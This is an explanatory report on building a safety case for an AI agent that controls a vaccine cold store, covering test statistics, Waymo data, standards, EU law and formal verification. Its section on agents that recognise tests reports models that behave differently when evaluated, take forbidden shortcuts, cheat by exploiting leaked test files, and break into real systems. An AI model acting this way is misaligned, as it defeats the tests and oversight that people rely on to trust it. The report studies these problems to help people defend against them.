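By the statistical rule of three, the health service needs about 30,000 deliveries with no wrong acceptances to show with 95% confidence that the agent wrongly accepts fewer than one load in 10,000. At 20 deliveries a day, that takes just over four years.

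As with the pallets, imperfect examination raises the number. If it catches only half of all wrong acceptances, the service needs 60,000 deliveries.

The service can gather the same evidence faster by testing the agent only on spoiled loads, because those are the only loads it can wrongly accept. If one load in 200 arrives spoiled, the 30,000 deliveries include about 150 spoiled loads, and a clean run means that the agent rejected all of them. Its error rate on spoiled loads is therefore below 3/150, or 2%, so it wrongly accepts fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all deliveries (0.02 × 1/200). The service can assemble 150 spoiled loads from its records, or by warming boxes of dummy vials, in much less than four years.

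This works only if the test loads resemble real spoiled ones. The bound depends on the share of loads that are spoiled. If a heatwave spoils one load in 20, an agent with the same 2% error rate will wrongly accept one delivery in 1,000.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the service would then need about 47,000 deliveries in total. The test record has to include failed attempts, because a team that makes a small correction and restarts the count after each failure can eventually get a clean run by luck. If the corrections do nothing and the true failure rate is one in 10,000, each new run of 30,000 deliveries has a 5% chance of being clean. The chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

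### What 271 million driverless miles show

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show a lower rate. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

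Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drive millions of miles a week, so they have since passed 275 million. Yet Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million.

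Evidence about more common harms accumulates faster. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about 3 crashes instead of the expected 58. The 95% upper bound for a count of 3 is 7.8, less than a seventh of 58, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

The comparison group is ordinary drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. It includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Police records also miss some human crashes, and the serious-injury comparison doesn't correct for this, so the human rate may be higher than stated, which would bias the comparison against Waymo.

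Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo notes that the cities where it operates get little or no snow and that it cannot adjust for the time of day.

The average also doesn't show how much results varied by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human rate, while front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it (88 instead of the 169 expected at the human rate, whoever was at fault). A defect that has not yet hurt anyone may not appear in the crash statistics at all. The school-bus defect that led to Waymo's recall, for example, would not have changed them.

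Waymo combines all its software versions in these figures because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. The 95% figure is therefore strong evidence about the fleet's past performance. To assess a new version, Waymo relies on a separate evaluation before release.

### When clean trials count for less

The rule of three treats every delivery as an independent trial, but failures often share a cause. Suppose the cold store's 30,000 deliveries came from 40 carriers, and the agent fails only when a carrier's loggers store the date in an unusual format. Each carrier then counts as roughly one trial, however many deliveries it made. The bound is about 3/40, so up to 7% of similar carriers might still trigger the fault.

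Repeating one simulated delivery 30,000 times has the same weakness. It would show how much the agent's answers vary between runs, which mattered for the ordering agents, but not how the agent would handle other deliveries.

Conditions also change after the tests end. The store may take on a new vaccine with a narrower temperature range, or summer may follow a winter trial. Drivers may also learn that the agent checks only the logger's highest reading. A dishonest driver will then make sure that reading looks good, and a larger share of spoiled loads will get past the agent. The health service can respond by keeping separate counts for each season, supplier and product, and by requiring approval again where a count is small.

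### Evidence after an update

After an update, the agent's earlier test results may no longer apply. If the supplier releases a new version every two weeks, each version handles only about 280 deliveries, far short of the 30,000 needed. Two weeks without an error would show only that the error rate is below 3/280, or about 1%, and that bound is about a hundred times too high.

The health service could refuse updates and use remote attestation to confirm that the tested version is still running. But the supplier may retire the old model, and staying on it means going without security fixes. The alternative is to accept updates and work out which test evidence still applies to the new version.

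Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent stays valid when the agent is updated. This includes the calibration of the probes, how fast the room warms, and the share of loads that arrive spoiled. It also includes the tests in which engineers sent the bad commands themselves, because those tests show how the thermostat and backup respond to such commands from any agent. An operator that relies more on safeguards like these has less to retest after each update.

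For delivery decisions, the service can rebuild the evidence quickly. If it keeps the files and examination results from 30,000 past deliveries, it can run the new version on all the files, perhaps overnight. The service can then use those deliveries to calculate a separate bound of 3/n for the new version. The developer must not have tuned the agent on the same files, so the service should keep some of them secret and add recent ones.

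Testing an updated agent's cooling decisions requires new simulations, because its commands would have produced temperatures that nobody recorded. The approval record is also less reliable after an update, because staff who caught the old version's errors may miss those of the new version, especially if it explains its proposals more persuasively.

An edit to the agent's standing instructions counts as an update too. In Hoang's chess test, adding one definition stopped OpenAI's Astra model from using a chess program. A new driver for the temperature probe doesn't change the agent, but it requires another round of hardware tests.

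### Benchmarks for physical agents

A supplier may offer published benchmark scores in place of some of these tests. Andon Labs' Butter-Bench has a language model direct a real robot through household errands such as delivering butter. When it appeared in October 2025, the best model scored 40% and people averaged 95%. SafeAgentBench, from 2024, gives agents 750 tasks, many of them hazardous, in a simulated home. The most cautious agent in the original tests refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions.

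These scores are too old to describe current models, but it is still useful to know what the two benchmarks measure. One tests whether an agent can finish a job and the other tests whether it recognises a job it should not do, so a high score on the first is no evidence of how the agent would score on the second.

No household benchmark covers vials beside a cold-air outlet, so a good score may help the health service choose a model but cannot replace the service's own tests.

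### Agents that recognise a test

Test results predict an agent's behaviour at work only if it behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

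A pessimistic calculation for the cold store would count only the runs in which the agent showed no such suspicion. If those runs made up 4% of 30,000 simulated deliveries, 1,200 would remain, and the bound would weaken from one in 10,000 to one in 400.

Even those 1,200 are uncertain, because an agent may recognise a test without saying so in writing. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes.

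An agent that suspects it is being tested may still behave as usual. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where the agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and that effect reversed when the stated purpose was wrong.

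A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests the opposite. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the first line of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same line added, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

The two results may be compatible. A line about measuring "agent behaviour" hints at the test's purpose, which is also what mattered in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. The evidence is limited because the second experiment used one environment and took a couple of days. Still, the two results suggest that a test can make an agent look either better or worse than it is at work, so an operator cannot correct for the difference by adding a safety margin in one direction.

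More realistic tests make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models acting as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. AISI also ran summaries of its staff's real coding tasks through the test software, to separate clues in the task from clues in the software. Models considered whether they were in a test much less often than with the standard tool on which AISI had built its software, but they could still tell tests from real use.

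Unlike a software laboratory, the health service can plant test deliveries in the real supply chain. A carrier brings a deliberately warmed box of dummy vials with ordinary labels and paperwork, and a staff member who knows about the test keeps the box from reaching a clinic. The agent then has little to distinguish the test from its daily work. At three boxes a week, the service would have its 150 spoiled loads in 50 weeks.

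Testers can also look directly for differences between how the agent behaves in simulation and in real work, as Hsu and Arnesen have begun to do. If the agent asks for a second thermometer reading on 40% of simulated deliveries but on only 5% of similar real ones, the simulated results do not reflect how it handles real deliveries.

Some agents pass a test by exploiting it, and AISI warns that a model that cheats may appear to have an ability it lacks. The cold store's agent could score perfectly on recorded deliveries if the testers had left a file in its folder whose name, "spoiled_03", revealed the answer. To catch this, someone should read the logs of successful runs as well as failed ones.

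Agents can also mistake real work for a test. In four cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic investigated in 2026, Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Testers at the cold store should therefore disconnect the real compressor before a simulated run instead of relying on a software setting to isolate it.

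## Writing and judging the safety case

After testing, the health service has test results, attestations, calibration records and inspection reports, each of which supports only a narrow claim. For example, the agent's rejection of 150 spoiled loads does not show that the thermostat works, nor does a matching hash show that the tests were adequate. A safety case combines this evidence into one argument that a reviewer can check and, if necessary, reject.

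### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a claim that names the site, the permitted actions, the period and the level of risk, because "the agent is safe" is too vague to test. The argument divides that claim into smaller ones and explains why together they are enough to establish it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, and the writers list the doubts that remain.

A long document can satisfy this form and still be worthless. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The contractor had left about 40% of the listed hazards open.

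### A short case for the cold store

The health service's main claim might read as follows:

"For twelve months from March, the agent may choose setpoints between 4 and 6 °C at this store. It may also accept deliveries from one named supplier on weekdays while staff are in the building. The chance that stored vaccine goes outside 2 to 8 °C is below 1 in 100 a year, and the agent wrongly accepts fewer than 1 in 10,000 deliveries. A person still releases each batch to the clinics."

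Five smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Support | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling: the store stays between 2 and 8 °C whatever setpoint the agent writes | Limits: a thermostat cuts the compressor's power at 2.7 °C and backup cooling starts at 6.2 °C; both withstood 500 bad commands | Either device could fail between monthly tests |
| Judgement: given true readings, the agent accepts fewer than 2% of spoiled loads | Tests: it rejected all 150 spoiled loads | Future loads may differ from the test loads |
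| Identity: the software in use is the software that passed the tests | Attested software: the hashes of the program, model and instructions match | Someone with access to the server could extract its key |
| Origin: each reading comes unaltered from a registered logger | Signed readings, with a counter, the settings and a calibration record | The carrier has custody of the logger during the journey |
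| Truth: the readings describe the vaccine in the box | Inspections: numbered seals, heat-sensitive labels and random checks | Random checks can miss a single bad load |

The claims depend on one another. The test results apply to today's agent only if the identity claim holds, and to today's delivery only if the origin and truth claims also hold.

### A hostile review

The reviewer should be someone who did not build the system and gains nothing from its approval. They could start by checking the arithmetic. One load in 200 arrives spoiled, so the agent's 2% bound alone uses up the whole target of 1 in 10,000 and leaves no room for false readings.

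Suppose one spoiled load in ten comes with good readings because the driver kept the logger cool. The agent accepts all of those and up to 2% of the others:

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ÷ 200 = 0.00059

That is about 1 in 1,700 deliveries, although the agent performs as it did in the tests. If seals and labels catch 95% of the falsified loads, the rate falls to about 1 in 8,700, which still misses the target. The health service could meet the target by testing the agent on 300 spoiled loads instead of 150. If the agent rejected them all, the bound on its own error rate would fall to 1%, and the total to about 1 in 14,000.

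The reviewer then asks what happens if the backup's probe is misplaced. If it hangs beside the cold-air outlet, the backup may not start when the rest of the room is too warm, so the cooling claim is false. The test with 500 bad commands could not have revealed this, because a computer simulated the room and supplied the probe's signals.

The case lacks a temperature map. To make one, staff would place loggers throughout the loaded room in summer and in winter. They would then put the backup's probe at the warmest point and the thermostat at the coldest. The EU's 2013 guidelines on distributing medicines call for such mapping before a storage area is used.

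The claims that a stolen key defeats depend on which key it is. A thief with a logger's key can sign "4 °C throughout" for any box, so the origin claim fails. The cooling claim still holds because the thermostat uses no keys, but only the seals, labels and random checks are left to keep a spoiled load from reaching the clinics. A thief with the server's attestation key can make an altered agent look approved, so the identity claim fails. The judgement claim fails too, because nobody knows whether the model that passed the tests is making the decisions.

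If the supplier replaces the model openly, the hash no longer matches and the verifier reports it. The judgement claim then has no support until the new model passes the tests. A hidden replacement is worse because the verifier may not detect it. If the model runs on the supplier's servers and the health service attests only the program that sends the requests, the hash will match no matter which model answers. The reviewer would then have to reject the identity claim even if nobody had replaced the model. The cooling claim still holds after either replacement, because it does not depend on the agent.

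The reviewer should also look for evidence that supports several claims at once. For example, a faulty reference thermometer could weaken both the cooling and truth claims. Comparing it with a second thermometer from another laboratory would expose the error.

### What the standards ask

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the standard closest to this approach. It covers products that operate without human supervision, mainly self-driving vehicles. Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise accident, was the main author of its first draft. The developer has to write a safety case, have an independent assessor examine it, and track indicators that would show when a claim is no longer true in service. For the cold store, one indicator would be how often the backup takes over, because the risk was calculated for about one takeover a year.

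UL 4600 lists the topics a safety case must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. This lets it apply to learned systems that nobody foresaw, but the result of an assessment depends heavily on the assessor's skill and independence.

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots and the work cells around them. It requires functions such as protective stops and speed limits, and it now includes the limits on contact force for robots that share space with people. Feng and colleagues place the standard in a tradition that treats safety as preventing harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. That tradition suits a robot whose task an engineer has defined. A language-model agent can receive a new task in a sentence, and that task may create hazards the engineer who assessed the cell never considered. For example, an arm movement that was harmless with a cardboard box may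 be dangerous with a knife.

The cold store has no robot, so ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is more relevant. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The cold store is the second case, since a conventional thermostat guards its AI-controlled cooling. It is much easier to argue that this design is safe than to argue the same for a learned model that serves as the thermostat.

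Engineers normally justify a safety function by estimating a rate of random failures for hardware and by tracing each software requirement to the code that fulfils it. Both methods are difficult to apply to a learned safety function. A particular kind of input can trigger the same mistake in a neural network every time, so its mistakes are not random like a worn relay's failures. The network's weights also contain no line that an engineer could match to a requirement such as "never allow 8 °C".

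TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to add them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is subtitled "Requirements", and the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, includes how security threats can affect safety. The comment period on the draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed only in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

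The University of York's AMLAS method (2021) gives more detailed guidance on the learned component. It starts from a safety requirement on the whole system and works through six stages: scope, model requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. For the cold store, the model might be required to reject at least 98% of spoiled loads, and at the data stage the developers would have to show that the training examples included every type of logger.

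York wrote AMLAS mainly for models that a developer trains once on labelled examples. The health service buys a general language model and cannot see what went into it, so it has almost no evidence for the data and training stages. It can compensate with more testing of its own, but it cannot reconstruct the missing evidence.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Until then, the 2006 machinery directive remains in force.

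| Date | Change in EU law |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Makers of digital products must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to listed uses, including safety components in water, gas and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in other regulated products; matching requirements for machinery are due |

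The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", so the manufacturer cannot certify them alone. A model that keeps learning in service is clearly self-evolving, but a model whose weights stay fixed after training may not be. Trade associations complained about this uncertainty, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*.

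Several of the regulation's design rules resemble the limits in the cold store. Neither the machine nor its users may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any intervention in that software.

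The AI Act would have added a second set of rules for AI in machinery. In July 2026 an amending regulation, often called the Digital Omnibus, took machinery out of the act's main regime. Under the text on EUR-Lex, only a few of the act's articles still apply to high-risk AI in machines. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped.

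That depends on what the Commission writes. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French workplace-risk body, makes the same point and notes that the regulation's general safety requirements apply fully in the meantime. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* is more critical, because AI now performs safety functions that mechanical guards once performed. The criticism is fair for the period from January 2027 to August 2028, when machines with learned safety functions will need outside assessment but the detailed AI requirements may not yet exist.

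IBF Solutions reports that four European manufacturers' associations first asked for the AI provisions to be delayed by at least 24 months, then dropped that request in March 2026. They still asked to postpone the rules on protecting software from corruption until December 2027, citing missing standards and costs of more than €1 million per platform. Trade unions opposed the delay. The starting date had not changed by autumn 2026, when *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, gave it as 20 January 2027.

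These laws may barely apply to the cold store's agent. The Machinery Regulation protects people in a danger zone in or around the machine, but a patient who receives a spoiled vaccine is in a clinic miles away. The amended AI Act excludes AI used solely to optimise performance from its definition of a safety component, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. An agent that saves electricity seems to fit the exclusion, but the exception seems to apply if it can also freeze vaccine. Rules on storing and distributing medicines are likely to matter more to the health service than either law.

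The United States has no single statute like the Machinery Regulation. Federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised serious hazards. The workplace-safety agency has no standard specifically for robots and has long relied on that duty and on general rules for guarding machines. CISA's guidance on AI in industrial control is voluntary. California's 2025 law on frontier AI is aimed at companies that train the largest models, not at operators of equipment.

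American rules for particular products are stricter. NHTSA can press a carmaker to recall vehicles, and the FDA requires validated systems and time-stamped audit trails for electronic records covered by its rules. A company could therefore have detailed duties for its vaccine records but very few for the AI agent that writes them.

None of these laws or published standards requires hardware attestation. An operator could use attestation to meet the EU requirement that a machine identify its software, but showing a version number on a screen and keeping a protected log might also be enough. Lawmakers have required such hardware where they expected fraud, as with the encrypted sensors in lorry tachographs, so they could require it for agents too.

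Regulators would also benefit from knowing how a company produced its test evidence. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison, who spent 17 years in the US government, recalls that companies submitted test reports as PDFs, some containing screenshots. Morrison now has a commercial interest in the issue, working for a company that sells hardware-backed certificates showing which data and code produced a result. A certificate could prove that the company ran the test with the 150 spoiled loads on the approved model, but the reviewer would still have to judge whether those loads resembled real ones.

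### Could a proof replace the argument?

Some researchers want stronger assurance than tests and inspections can give. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that powerful AI should run only with a mathematical proof that it meets human requirements. Trusted hardware would block any program that lacked a valid proof. People would not need to trust the AI that found the proof, because a small, simple program can check even a proof that was very hard to find.

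David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It needs a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a specification that states what is acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the cold store, the world model might state that the room warms by at most 0.1 °C a minute, and the specification might require the room to stay below 8 °C. The verifier would then prove that the backup always starts in time.

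Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof applies only to the model, not to the world. If someone props the door open in July and the room warms by 0.15 °C a minute, the vaccine spoils even though the proof is still correct. Dickson also argued that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model precisely, such as human biology, and that any guarantee about physical equipment would need continual inspection.

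Supporters reply that Dalrymple and colleagues state their guarantees relative to the world model and never promised certainty about the world. The model can also be cautious. One that allows any warming rate up to 0.3 °C a minute covers the open door, but it also makes the backup start earlier. David Manheim (2024) answered with the example of a self-driving car. Engineers can prove that the car will not cause a crash if stated assumptions about its sensors and brakes hold, and those assumptions are few enough to examine one by one.

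In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann accepts that trust shifts to the specifications and assumptions, which people must then audit carefully. Ammann proposes a monitor that checks during operation whether observations still fit the world model, much as a residual test does. The monitor might raise the alarm too late, so it reduces Dickson's problem without removing it.

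Dickson's objection matters much more for some of the cold store's claims than for others. A proof would strengthen the cooling claim, provided staff had mapped the temperatures, because the physics of a cooled room is simple. But no realistic world model covers a driver who moves the logger to a cool bag, so the truth claim would still rest on seals, labels and inspections.

Ammann points out that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question and not another. Trusted hardware can help here, because if the proof names a program's hash and the server attests the same hash, the recipient has evidence that the proof is about the program the server is running. The plan lists confidential computing among the relevant techniques but says that adapting them needs further work.

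### What ARIA's programme has achieved

The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder that has backed it with £59 million. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The aim was to show frontier AI doing economically useful work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

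ARIA has since narrowed the plan twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving so quickly that a team specialising in AI for this purpose no longer seemed worth funding. The agency moved £18 million from that work to software tools for building and checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency then cancelled a planned second funding call for applications that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, now the director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

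Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start using formal proofs, because a program matches its mathematical model much more closely than a cold room does. An earlier American military programme put a formally verified operating-system core into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the core withstood sustained attacks by hired testers. Such proofs used to take too much human effort for large systems, but AI can now do much of the work.

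The change leaves operators of physical equipment waiting. Existing physical projects will continue to their planned end, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Ammann still lists industrial control and vaccine supply among possible later applications, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. The plan also includes a formally certified version of the simplex design, though a health service can already build an uncertified one from ordinary parts and support it with tests.

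### Keeping records

After approval, the health service must keep checking whether its safety case is still true. The Machinery Regulation requires that, for the machines it covers, logs of interventions and of new versions of safety software remain available for at least five years, and records of safety decisions by self-evolving systems for at least one year.

One year is too short a time to keep records for a vaccine with a two-year shelf life. If a clinic finds a weak batch after 18 months, an investigator would need the raw readings, the agent's report, the signed hashes and the calibration record from the day of delivery. The health service should keep all of these, including the copies held by another organisation, until well after the last dose from the batch has expired.

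### Reporting incidents

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to report some security problems, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the one on a severe incident within a month.

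The act would require a logger's maker to report that criminals were using a flaw in the logger to forge temperatures, but it does not require the health service to report a batch that its agent froze by mistake. The AI Act has a separate duty to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and the Commission must reflect that duty in the new machinery requirements by August 2028.

The health service should therefore write its own reporting rule into the case. The rule should cover events that cause no damage, such as a nurse catching a spoiled load after the agent had accepted it, because these are more common than injuries and reveal the same faults. Each report should include the original log so that an outsider can check for omissions like those in Cruise's reports.

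### Withdrawing authority

Each claim in the case needs a condition that ends the agent's authority if the claim fails. The health service has to agree on these conditions before approval, while nobody has a decision to defend.

| Event | Claim in doubt | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| The backup takes over twice in a month | Cooling | The controller returns to 5 °C and refuses the agent's setpoints |
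| The agent accepts a spoiled load | Judgement | Staff quarantine recent deliveries and take over acceptance |
| A hash does not match | Identity | The agent loses all authority until the service knows what is running |
| A logger's key may have leaked | Origin | Staff revoke the key and quarantine every delivery that relied on it since the last trusted check |
| An inspector finds a broken seal or a darkened label | Truth | Staff quarantine the consignment and inspect more of that supplier's deliveries |

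Some changes, such as a rising share of spoiled loads, undermine the case without any single alarming event. The health service should therefore recalculate the figures every month and let the approval expire after twelve months unless a reviewer renews it.

Any staff member on duty should be able to suspend the agent on suspicion alone, using a switch the agent cannot access. The agent should regain its authority only after the reviewer accepts a corrected safety case. The store also needs enough trained people to handle 20 deliveries a day by hand. If it has let them go, managers will be under pressure to keep the agent running after the conditions for stopping it have been met.
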